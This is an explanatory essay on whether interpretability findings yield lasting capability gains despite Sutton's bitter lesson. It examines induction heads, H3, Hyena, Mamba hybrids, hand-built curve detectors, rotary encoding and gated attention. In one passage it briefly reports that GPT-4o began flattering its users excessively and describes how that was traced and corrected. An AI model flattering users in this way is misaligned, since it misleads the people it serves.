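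Philosophers since Ryle have argued about what goes wrong in a sentence such as "The number two is blue". Ryle thought such sentences were meaningless, which was the orthodox view in the 1940s and 50s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they break rules of grammar. Some philosophers think they mean something but express no claim, or express one that is neither true nor false. Others think they are true or false like any other sentence, but pointless to say. Still others think the speaker takes something untrue for granted, in this case that numbers have colours.

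Whatever the right explanation, "The number two is green" is odd in a way that plain falsehoods such as "2 + 2 = 5" are not, and its denial, "The number two isn't green", is just as odd. Neither "Interpretability will bring no lasting gains in capability" nor its denial is odd in this way. Chan understood both, and moved some way from the claim towards its denial when he read about Mamba. The claim is meaningful and could be true, and anyone can check it, at least roughly, by listing the improvements that came out of interpretability and looking for them in the latest models.

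Ryle's charge does fit one version of the reply. Sutton says that certain systems level off and then lose. A chess program can do that because it has a level of performance, but a diagram of a circuit has none. In the toy formula, only the program has a loss L. So someone who said that interpretability's findings themselves lose to computation would be treating a description as a competitor. But Chan wrote about structure that people build into networks, and a network with extra structure does have a loss.

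People outside philosophy often use "category error" loosely, for any statement applied to the wrong kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar dictionary definition, on which the mistake is to give something a quality that properly belongs only to things of another category. If "properly" just means "truly", then calling the number two odd, which is an ordinary falsehood, counts as a category mistake because only other numbers are odd. The loose charge against the reply has the same weakness. It amounts to claiming that Sutton's verdict isn't true of findings about networks, and to show that, a critic has to look at what people do with the findings.

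### Equivocation, or a sound point about one use

The short form of the reply, that human knowledge loses and interpretability produces human knowledge, equivocates on "knowledge", meaning that it uses the word in two different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of concluding that death is happiness from the premises "the end of life is death" and "happiness is the end of life". "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second.

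This is a better diagnosis than category error because it identifies the faulty step without implying anything about whether the conclusion is true. Death could still be happiness even though the argument fails to show it. Likewise, interpretability might have no effect on capabilities, but anyone who believes that needs a different argument.

People who make this argument often word it more carefully. Chan spoke only of additional structure, and the sceptics whom Potts answers say that simple systems that scale beat highly customised ones informed by human knowledge. Either phrase can keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If additional structure usually fails, and a designer uses the induction circuit to add structure, then that design will probably fail. This argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to the engineer with the dead units, who adds no structure.

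A defender could also treat the reply as an analogy and argue that built-in knowledge of networks will fade as built-in chess knowledge did. The strength of the analogy depends on how similar the two kinds of knowledge are. A rule about rooks gives the system an answer, and so does a copied circuit, which is an answer an earlier network found. Smaller first steps give the system no answers but help it find its own. The history of chess is therefore fair but not conclusive evidence about copied circuits, and hardly any evidence about smaller first steps.

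Potts accepts that the bitter lesson will eventually apply to interpretability proposals to the extent that they are highly customised, but he denies that they have to be. His example is an improved way of representing each token's position in a transformer, which he says came from careful study of the model and brought in "no human priors". One good example is enough to refute the claim that every such proposal is customised, but it doesn't show how many are. The example also depends on counting as interpretability a good deal of informal analysis that many people would call ordinary engineering.

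Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, makes a similar claim for itself. It says people commonly mistake its approach, which it calls intentional design, for writing networks by hand or baking in human heuristics. It says it wants to guide training by understanding what the network is learning, and that this puts it "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its distinction is the right one because it concerns whether knowledge is built into the network or used to guide its training.

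That alone doesn't settle the matter in Goodfire's favour, because a method can avoid hard-wired preconceptions and still scale badly. Javed asked who would produce synthetic data if the engineers went on holiday, and a similar question applies here. If a person has to read through features and decide, at each stage of training, which ones the network should keep, little or no domain knowledge goes into the agent, but progress depends on how fast people can read. If software does the reading, the method can scale with computation.

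The warning therefore clearly applies when designers build an insight into a system as a fixed part. It may also apply to methods that need a person at every step. Sutton's histories don't cover other uses of insight.

### Insight that isn't needed and insight that doesn't help

The safety researcher Nate Soares accepts much of the bitter lesson but still worries about how little we understand AI systems, a worry that people cite the lesson to dismiss. He thinks the leading AI engineers have taken the lesson to heart. In his view, it leaves open that there is something to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally, but it suggests that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably keep revealing little about how they work.

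This is a prediction about what AI companies will do. Soares also expects trouble if someone gains the insight anyway. He guesses that a close look at a trained network would reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks, like the code in an old program that seems to run smoothly. He thinks anyone who untangled it well enough to aim the system would also make it more accurate and quicker to notice opportunities. He expects such work to produce its first big gains in capability before its first big gains in alignment, and to reveal what is wrong with an architecture before it reveals that an AI has the wrong goals. These are guesses, which he supports mostly with comparisons.

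Soares can hold both views because an insight may be useful without being necessary. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genetics, and genetics still made breeding faster once it was understood. The success of scaling shows that engineers can make great progress without understanding their networks. But the reply answers the worry about spillover only if understanding wouldn't add much to that progress.

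That stronger claim may turn out to be correct. Potts describes a moderate form of it, that at this early stage collecting evidence messily takes less effort than stopping to work out deeper theories. He thinks this may be a reasonable position for someone deciding where to put effort, though he hopes other people will bet against it. He also reports a case that fits it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem in its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and changed the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or examined particular weights. If most faults in AI systems are like this one, detailed knowledge of internals will speed up AI very little. But the reason would have nothing to do with built-in domain knowledge, and Sutton's histories wouldn't be evidence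 for it.

### What an insight is worth when it brings no floor

The toy formula can show how much depends on where an insight goes. Using invented numbers again, suppose the general method has loss C^(−0.1) and the method with built-in knowledge has loss 0.2 + 0.5·C^(−0.1), where 0.2 is the floor.

Suppose engineers who study trained networks find and repair a fault in the general method. The repair cuts A, the part of the loss that computation can reduce, from 1 to 0.9. It adds no floor to the loss, because it builds in no assumptions about the task. The improved loss is 0.9·C^(−0.1).

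To match this without the repair, the old method needs k times as much computation, where

(k·C)^(−0.1) = 0.9·C^(−0.1)

C cancels out, so k = (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9. This number is the compute multiplier: the old method would need about 2.9 times as much computation to match the improved one. A 10% cut in loss gives such a large multiplier because loss falls slowly as computation grows.

| Computation C | General method | General method with the repair | Knowledge-built method |
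|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 9,500 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

At C = 1, the repair helps much less than built-in knowledge, which has a multiplier of 35. But that multiplier keeps falling as computation grows, while the repair's multiplier is 2.9 at every scale. Someone who looked only at the losses might miss this, because the gap between the repaired and unrepaired methods narrows from 0.10 to 0.01 down the table. The computation saved by the repair grows from 1.9 units at C = 1 to nearly 19 billion at C = ten billion.

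The repair also makes the general method overtake the knowledge-built one sooner. The two now draw level when 0.9·C^(−0.1) = 0.2 + 0.5·C^(−0.1), which gives C^(−0.1) = 0.5 and C = 2^10 = 1,024. Before the repair, C was about 9,500. If computation doubles every two years, the general method catches up in 20 years instead of 26, so human insight has made Sutton's prediction come true six years sooner. Nothing in his essay is an objection to this kind of insight, but anyone who fears faster AI progress has good reason to count it as spillover.

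An insight that improved the exponent would help even more, because the multiplier would grow with scale. If α rose from 0.1 to 0.11 and nothing else changed, the multiplier would be about 4 at a million units of computation and 10 at ten billion.

Suppose a designer instead uses the same finding to add a fixed part to the network. The part again cuts A to 0.9, but it is slightly wrong and adds a floor of 0.02. At C = 1 the multiplier is 2.3, not much worse than the repair's, so an early test would hardly distinguish the two. The advantage shrinks as C grows and disappears at C = 5^10, about 9.8 million, after which the fixed part does harm. Nobody has measured whether real findings about internals come with floors, and it probably varies, but the risk is far greater for a designer who copies a circuit into an architecture than for an engineer who uses the same circuit to find out why training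 went wrong.

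## Findings about internals that are copied into a design

Designers can take an algorithm that one network learned in training and build it into a new one. This is the use of interpretability closest to what Sutton warned against. The best-known attempt is H3, whose designers started from induction heads. Chan recalls that H3 alarmed safety researchers on Twitter, and that this was one reason he and a colleague wrote a post on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research at all.

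### How an induction head completes a sequence

Given the tokens "red fox saw red", a model with an induction circuit will raise the probability that "fox" comes next, even if the pair "red fox" never occurred in its training data.

An attention head works with three lists of numbers at each position in the text: a query, a key and a value. It computes them from whatever the lower layers have left at that position. To decide how much position i should draw on position j, it multiplies the query at i by the key at j, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

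weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / Σₖ e^score(i, k)

Here k runs over every position up to i. The head adds the values in those proportions and writes the result to position i.

As in the "Ms Okafor" example, the circuit needs two heads, and they have to be in different layers. The lower one gives nearly all its weight to the position just before, which produces these labels:

| Position | Token | Label from the lower head |
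|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | fox | after "red" |
| 3 | saw | after "fox" |
| 4 | red | after "saw" |

At position 4, the higher-layer head turns the current token into a query for the label "after red". Only the key at position 2 matches. If that match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, position 2 gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. The head therefore copies almost only "fox", which makes "fox" more probable as the next token. A model with a single layer can't do this, because the higher head has to read the lower head's labels.

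The higher head is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and make that token more probable. Because the tokens are random, grammar and facts can't help, so the circuit contains a rule that works for any pair of tokens rather than a list of which words go together.

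Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. Most of the models' in-context learning, meaning here that they predict late tokens in a text better than early ones, appeared in the same period. The researchers suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect. For large models, it was mostly correlational.

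*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later, more direct test. The researchers switched off every induction head in three models and had each model predict synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little or no difference. All three models are small, though, and the task suits induction.

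### What state-space models lacked

Attention is expensive on long texts because every token can look at every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 such pairs, and a text of 2,000 tokens has about two million. State-space models avoid the pairs by carrying a summary of the text forward, called the state:

xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ

yᵢ = C·xᵢ + D·uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the state, and yᵢ is the output. The model learns A, B, C and D during training. It needs only the current state to produce the next token, however long the text is.

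Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and D = 0. Then the output at position 4 is u₄ + 0.5·u₃ + 0.25·u₂ + 0.125·u₁. The token at position 2 always gets a weight of 0.25, whether it is "fox" or a comma. The weight in a state-space layer of this kind depends only on how far back the token is, which engineers call time invariance, whereas the weight in an attention head depends on what the tokens are.

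In 2022, state-space models did very well on sound and other signals but lagged behind transformers on language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) investigated why by testing two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a marker appears twice in a series of letters, and the model has to recall the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

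| Model | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state-space designs. Gated State Spaces was designed specifically for language, yet it did barely better than guessing on sequences of only 30 tokens. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't choose which tokens to remember based on what came just before them, and couldn't compare tokens at different places in the text.

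They cared about such small puzzles because of interpretability research. They wrote that, according to Olsson and colleagues, the ability to solve variants of these tasks accounts for most in-context learning in transformers. Olsson and colleagues had been less definite about large models.

### What H3 added

The H3 layer makes three streams from its input, which its designers call Q, K and V after the query, key and value of attention. It combines them as

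output = Q × SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) × V)

where each SSM is a state-space model. The shift model holds the last few inputs, moving each one along a place at every step. The diagonal model can hold something for the rest of the text. The multiplications are position by position.

The associative recall task shows how this works. In the simplified version below, K and Q are 1 when the token is "a" and 0 otherwise. V is the number at that position, or 0 for letters. The shift model delays K by one place, and the diagonal model keeps a running total.

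| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K after the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted K × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

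The shifted K lets the 2 into memory because "a" came just before it, and Q lets the 2 out when "a" returns. The layer would need more copies of this arrangement for the keys b, c and d. This closely resembles the induction circuit, since the shift plays the role of the lower head and the multiplication by Q does the matching. But the induction head looks back through the text when an answer is needed, whereas H3 has to store each item under its key as it processes the text.

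### How much better H3 was

Fu and colleagues then trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Layers with attention | Perplexity |
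|---|---|---|
| S4D | 0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 0 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 12 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces hybrid | 2 | 19.8 |
| H3 hybrid | 2 | 19.6 |

Among the models without attention, H3 cut the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4, which is good evidence that the puzzles had identified a real weakness. The hybrids provide weaker evidence. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0 point, but the Gated State Spaces hybrid beat it by 0.8, although its state-space layers had nearly failed the induction task. The obvious explanation is that two attention layers are enough to supply the induction that the other layers lack. If so, about four-fifths of the H3 hybrid's lead over the transformer did not come from the parts that interpretability had inspired.

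Larger hybrids also did well. With 2.7 billion parameters, the H3 hybrid had a lower perplexity on the Pile, a large text collection, than GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size (5.4 against 5.7). Another group trained GPT-Neo, so the gap may partly reflect differences in training as well as architecture. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That speed comes from carrying a state forward, an advantage state-space models already had before the H3 research on induction heads.

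### Hyena

Two months later, a team that included several of H3's designers published a successor, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023). They asked whether an operation that needs less compute could replace attention altogether. They thought it might, partly because H3 and work on induction heads suggested that language models use only a small part of what attention can do. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* also quotes their acknowledgement that Hyena "would not have been possible without" several bodies of work, including research on the mechanisms of transformers.

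Hyena repeats two steps as many times as the designer likes. The layer filters the sequence so far, giving each earlier position a weight that depends on its distance, and multiplies the result by another stream made from the input:

zₙ₊₁ = xₙ × (hₙ ∗ zₙ)

Here z₁ is the value stream, each x is a further stream from the input, ∗ is the filtering, and h lists the weights by distance. H3 is the case with two repetitions, and Gated State Spaces is the case with one. Both use a state-space model to determine h, while Hyena learns it with a small network, though the designers still make the weights decay with distance.

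Poli and colleagues extended the puzzles to much longer sequences. On associative recall at 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena got 97.2% right and H3 got 0.6%. H3 had solved the same task almost perfectly at 20 tokens, so its design was good enough for its designers' test but not for a harder version. But the scores also reflect how well each model trained. An ordinary transformer reached only 32.4% at 30,000 tokens, even though its attention heads can represent the solution.

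On the Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a transformer of the same size, and used about 18% fewer arithmetic operations in training. That is a compute multiplier of roughly 1.2, or slightly less given the worse score. With models of about 125 million parameters there was almost no saving. Hyena ran faster than ordinary attention only on sequences longer than about 2,000 tokens, because current chips handle its operations less efficiently. At 64,000 tokens it was about 100 times as fast as a highly optimised form of attention. The team had not tested it on language above a billion parameters.

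### Did H3 build in an algorithm or make one learnable?

H3 doesn't quite contain the induction algorithm as a finished part. If it did, Sutton's objection to building in "what we have discovered" would apply directly. Training sets the weights that produce Q, K and V, and before training they hold no information about which tokens count as keys or what to do with them. To prove that a set of weights can solve associative recall, Fu and colleagues worked one out by hand, but the models in their experiments learned their weights through training.

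H3 has a short memory of recent tokens, a long memory, and two places to multiply, all built in to make the algorithm easy to find. The short memory is closest to a copied component. In a transformer, a head has to learn during training to look one position back, while the shift in H3 does something like this from the start. This is a mild assumption about sequences, comparable to the one about images in convolution.

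So these designers used interpretability to identify what a network should be able to learn, and they changed the architecture until it could. Sutton asks for systems "that can discover like we can", and a layer that can discover induction is closer to that than one with induction built in. The finding also gave designers a test they could run on two-layer models, which took less compute than training a language model for each idea. Poli and colleagues report that designs ranked the same on their puzzles as on real text.

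Even so, the sequel followed Sutton's pattern. Hyena is a more general version of H3 that learns the shape of its filters, which H3's designers had specified themselves. H3 was the best design of its kind for about two months.

### Curve detectors rewritten by hand

A purer case of copying comes from computer vision. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal Distill, reported that every vision model its authors had explored in detail contained neurons that respond to curves. They studied these neurons closely because researchers disagreed about whether neurons in vision models represent anything meaningful. They focused on ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, each of which responds most strongly to curves facing a particular direction.

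In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds these neurons. Early units detect small patches of stripes. Later ones combine the stripes into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those. At each step, a unit has positive weights for smaller shapes that lie along the curve it detects. The ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, so someone who understands one understands most of the rest. This cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

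Chris Olah, a co-author, then set the weights of a new network by hand, without looking at the original's. This is a much stricter test than labelling neurons, because a wrong account of the mechanism would produce a network that doesn't detect curves. The handmade neurons responded much as the trained ones do to artificial curves across a range of sizes and orientations. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, so it is much larger than a toy example. But the copy didn't handle colours and textures as the original does.

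The copy also reflected only what its makers understood in 2021. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) described more curve features, found with sparse autoencoders, that fill gaps between the orientations of the known neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the autoencoder features are both fragments of a single continuous representation of a curve's direction, covering all 360 degrees. On this account, the copy reproduced the ten neurons accurately but captured only ten samples of that representation. In the toy formula, this kind of omission produces a floor.

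The handmade curve detectors were not meant to improve image recognition, and such copies seldom would, because training already produces the features being copied. The Distill group found curve detectors in every vision model it examined. Building them in means the network doesn't have to learn them, which helps when data or computation is scarce but matters very little when both are plentiful.

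*Improving CNNs with Klein Networks* is an example of the scarce case. It reports on vision networks with a handmade structure based on the Klein bottle, a closed surface that mathematicians have used to organise the edges and lines in small patches of photographs. These networks did much better than standard networks when trained on noisy images of handwritten digits and tested on clean ones, or the reverse. They also transferred between handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. Whatever its source, this structure is knowledge about images, and Sutton would expect such knowledge to help in tests on small sets of digits.

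Copying can be more useful when the new architecture couldn't have learned the algorithm on its own, as with state-space models before H3. It can also be useful when the copy takes much less compute to run than the original.

### A language model in C

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, describes a limiting case in which people understand language models well enough to write, without training or other numerical optimisation, a C program as good as GPT-2, the model OpenAI released in 2019. They would know why each rule in the program belonged there.

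The work on curve detectors is very far from this goal. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, about 30,000 times as many as the curve circuit. Rotational symmetry made the curve circuit much easier to explain, and nobody knows whether language has any symmetry that would help as much. Much of what GPT-2 learned is probably also miscellaneous, such as which names go with which places, and no short explanation would cover it.

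If someone did manage it, whether the program would scale would depend on how they got the miscellaneous part in. If people typed in every fact and exception, the program would consist entirely of built-in knowledge. It would stay at GPT-2's level, because running it on a larger computer wouldn't improve it. To answer Javed's question, progress would stop while the engineers were on holiday. Anyone with more computation could beat the program by training a larger network, just as OpenAI surpassed GPT-2 by training a larger successor.

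But an author who understood GPT-2 that well probably wouldn't type in the facts. They would write a procedure that reads a large body of text and puts each fact where the program can use it. This new learning method might need far less computation than gradient descent, since its author would know what a good language model has to contain, and it would improve with more text and larger machines. Nothing in Sutton's essay is an argument against such a method, and it would be an enormous capability spillover.

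The bitter lesson therefore predicts what will happen to the program, but little about the effect of the understanding that went into it. Bushnaq expects understanding this deep to make models easier to align and improve.

### Chan's claim against later models

Chan claimed in 2023 that no advance that designers credited to interpretability had reached state-of-the-art models or persisted with scaling. He was right about H3 and Hyena. The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, while GPT-3, released more than two years earlier, had 175 billion.

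"None has persisted with scaling" is no longer true of the family of architectures they belonged to. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with attention on language, and names time invariance as the remaining limitation. Mamba, from December 2023, removed that limitation by letting the current token change how the state updates. Like Fu and colleagues, companies then began to build hybrids, with many Mamba-type layers and a few attention layers. AI21 Labs released Jamba in 2024. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H followed in 2025, and Nvidia kept the mixture in Nemotron 3, which it announced in December 2025. Some of these hybrids have tens of billions of parameters.

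It is much less clear that interpretability deserves the credit. The ingredients of H3 and its successors have quite different origins:

| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| A state that each input updates | Control theory |
| Starting values that help the state retain the past | Mathematics of approximating signals |
| Fast filtering on graphics chips | Signal processing and hardware engineering |
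| Multiplying streams together | Linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention |
| The associative recall test | Work on neural memory from 2016 |
| The induction test | Interpretability |
| A few full attention layers in hybrids | The transformer |

Interpretability contributed the induction test and a reason to believe that associative recall mattered. This helped because Gated State Spaces scored 78% on associative recall against attention's 100%, a gap that a designer might have blamed on poor tuning. Its 6.8% on the induction test is hard to explain away. The Mamba designers used an induction test as well. But state-space researchers already knew that their models lagged on language, and they would probably have found the missing abilities without Olsson and colleagues, perhaps some months later, though nobody has measured the delay.

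The hybrids weaken the connection further. Results for the Gated State Spaces hybrid suggest that two attention layers can do the induction for a whole model. If so, a company that keeps some attention layers doesn't need its other layers to imitate induction heads.

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* had the impression that all the papers using interpretability to advance capabilities relied on Anthropic's research on transformer circuits. If that is right, H3, Hyena and Mamba are closer to one case than three, and are weak evidence of how the next finding will fare. They are also only the published cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the full architectures of their most capable models, so outsiders can't check Chan's claim for the models where it matters most. If one of these companies had gained from copying a circuit into a design, it would have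 good commercial reasons to keep that secret.

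## Findings about internals that improve a general method

The thread under Chan's comment lists exceptions to the bitter lesson, such as residual connections and better ways of encoding position. Unlike H3, these didn't start as attempts to reproduce something a trained network had learned. They change parts that a transformer uses whatever its task, much as the engineer with the dead units changed the training steps. Potts takes his main example from the same list.

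It is usually easy to check whether such a change works at scale, but harder to tell whether it came from understanding networks, because people tend to publish an explanation with a design even when they found the design by trial and error.

### Positional encodings

Attention on its own ignores word order. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a query by a key, and neither depends on where its token stands. Within one layer, someone could shuffle all the earlier tokens and the head's output for the current token would stay the same. The original transformer, from 2017, dealt with this by adding a list of numbers to each token's vector at the input, with a different list for every position. The entries are sines and cosines that oscillate at different speeds. In the notation of *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024), the even-numbered ones are

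sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

where pos is the position, d is the length of the vector and i picks out the entry.

A case with only two entries shows the trouble with this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the query at position m is the token's own content q plus a position vector pₘ = (cos mθ, sin mθ), and the key at position n is k plus pₙ. The score is then

(q + pₘ)·(k + pₙ) = q·k + pₘ·pₙ + q·pₙ + pₘ·k

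The second term equals cos((m − n)θ), so it depends only on the distance between the tokens. The last two terms depend on each token's absolute position. With q = k = (1, 0) and θ = 30°, a query at position 5 and a key at position 3 get a score of 0.63. The same tokens at positions 12 and 10, still two apart, get 3.00. An adjective relates to the noun after it in the same way on page one and page nine, so the network has to learn to compensate for an irrelevant difference in scores. It is also never trained on the vectors for positions beyond the length of its longest training text.

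Researchers next tried feeding the distance between tokens into attention directly, an approach that the survey *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) calls relative position encoding. Rotary encoding reaches the same end more cheaply. Its designers began with a requirement, which Kim, Min and Cho (2022), in *TransforMatcher*, restate: the product of a query and a key should depend on their positions only through m − n. In two dimensions, a head can meet it by turning the query through the angle mθ and the key through nθ:

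rotated q = (q₁ cos mθ − q₂ sin mθ, q₁ sin mθ + q₂ cos mθ)

If q and k start out at angles a and b, the score becomes

|q| |k| cos(a − b + (m − n)θ)

In the example, the query at position 5 rotates by 150° to (−0.87, 0.50), and the key at position 3 rotates by 90° to (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.50. At positions 12 and 10, the query and key become (1, 0) and (0.50, −0.87), and their dot product is again 0.50. The rotation adds no parameters and doesn't change the length of either vector.

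If a pair of dimensions turns 30° per position, distances of 2 and 14 give the same angle, since 14 × 30° is a full turn plus 60°. A real head therefore splits its queries and keys into many pairs and turns each at its own speed, so different dimensions respond to distance at different scales, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates.

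The first measured gains from rotary encoding were modest. According to the survey, RoFormer, the model that introduced it, learned faster in pre-training than BERT, a standard language model of the time, and clearly beat it on three of six datasets. The larger benefit came later, when engineers found that slowing the rotations let a model handle texts much longer than those it had trained on. Potts says the newer encodings helped make today's very long context windows possible, and that scaling up absolute encodings would not have been enough.

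He gives part of the credit to study of the transformer's "learned representations", but this is doubtful for rotary encoding. Its derivation starts from a property that the attention score should have and solves for an encoding that produces it, which doesn't require examining a trained network. People may have become dissatisfied with absolute encodings partly by looking at what models did with them. But the solution came from analysing the architecture, which people had designed, rather than anything a network had learned.

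Potts's "no human priors" is also a little too strong. Rotary encoding assumes that the relation between two tokens depends on the distance between them, not their absolute positions. That is a symmetry, like the one in convolution, and Sutton wanted symmetries left out. But it isn't knowledge of language. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) used the same encoding for speech, and Kim and colleagues used it to match points between photographs.

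The assumption has also lasted. Alibaba's Qwen team kept rotary encoding in the 125-billion-parameter model described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (August 2026). The team also trained a variant with no positional encoding in its attention layers, and the two hardly differed during pre-training. After post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the variant was much more likely to generate text without stopping. Three-quarters of the model's layers already read text in order, which probably explains why the encoding mattered so little during pre-training. A general method that learned order entirely for itself would be more in Sutton's spirit, and this result suggests that it may not be far off.

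### Why attention needs somewhere to look

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that when a model attends only to the most recent tokens, the obvious way to handle endless conversations, its performance collapses once that window no longer includes the first few tokens of the text. This was surprising because the opening words of a conversation seldom matter much thousands of tokens later. When the researchers kept those first tokens, which they called attention sinks, along with the recent ones, models could process up to four million tokens.

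Sinks form because of softmax, the function that turns scores into weights. The weights are always positive and sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something. Suppose a head can attend to three earlier tokens, all irrelevant, each with a value of 4. If each scores 1, each gets a third of the weight and the head writes 4 to the current position. Lowering all three scores to −10 doesn't change the result, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

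If we add a fourth token with a value of 0 and a score of 6, while the others stay at 1, the others share only 2% of the weight and the head writes 0.08. The head is nearly off because almost all of its attention goes to a token that contributes nothing. Training tends to turn the first token into this kind of sink, since every later token can attend to it. Several groups have found that the value vectors of sink tokens are unusually small, as this account predicts.

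The arrangement works, but to make one token score so highly, the network gives it enormous activations. In the model Qwen3-235B, two entries in the first token's vector exceed 1,000. Numbers that large cause rounding errors in training and make it hard to store the activations in fewer bits, which engineers do to run models more cheaply.

### Gated attention

A gate gives a head a direct way to be quiet. It multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the head computes from the current token:

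gated output = output × σ(x·w), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the current token's vector and w is a list of learned weights. If x·w is −4, the gate is 0.018 and the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of doing this, mostly in a 15-billion-parameter model that uses about 2.5 billion of its parameters for each token. They put gates at five points in the attention layer and varied whether the heads shared them. The table gives the perplexity of some of these models after training on 400 billion tokens, and the share of attention that went to the first token.

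| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.03 | 46.7% |
| On the values, before attention mixes them | 5.82 | 29.7% |
| On the output, with all heads sharing one set of gates | 5.80 | 30.1% |
| On the output, one gate for each head | 5.79 | 7.3% |
| On the output, one gate for each entry of each head | 5.76 | 4.8% |

Adding one gate per head took 1.6 million parameters and cut perplexity by 0.23, whereas enlarging the model by 400 million parameters in the ordinary way cut it by 0.06. Gating added less than 2% to the running time.

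Removing the sink doesn't explain most of that gain, though. When all heads shared one set of gates, the first token still took 30% of the attention, yet perplexity improved about 85% as much as in the best version. Qiu and colleagues offer another reason. An attention layer multiplies the values by one table of weights and its output by another, with only a weighted sum in between, so the two tables act as a single limited one. A gate between them lets the layer compute more. Rescaling each head's output at the same point, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.85.

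The sink seems to matter more for long texts. The team took models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and extended them to 128,000 by adjusting the rotary encoding. Before the change, the gated and ungated models scored about the same on a long-text test at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). Afterwards, at the same length, the gated model scored 72.9 and the ungated model 37.9. The team hypothesizes that the ungated model relied on its sinks to balance the weights and that the new rotations disrupted this.

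Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model, doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, raised perplexity from 7.4 to 9.2 without gating and from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. In a longer training run, the ungated model broke down at the higher rate.

The order of events weakens the case for interpretability. Neural networks have used gates since the 1990s. The team became interested in them partly because another group's design, which used gates to choose between specialised attention heads, kept most of its advantage when it had only one head. The team then trained dozens of variants, kept the best, and examined activations mainly to explain the result. This looks like trial and error backed by a good deal of computation, an approach Sutton would recognise. The committee that gave the paper a best-paper award at NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning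 conference, remarked that the work was possible only with industrial-scale computing.

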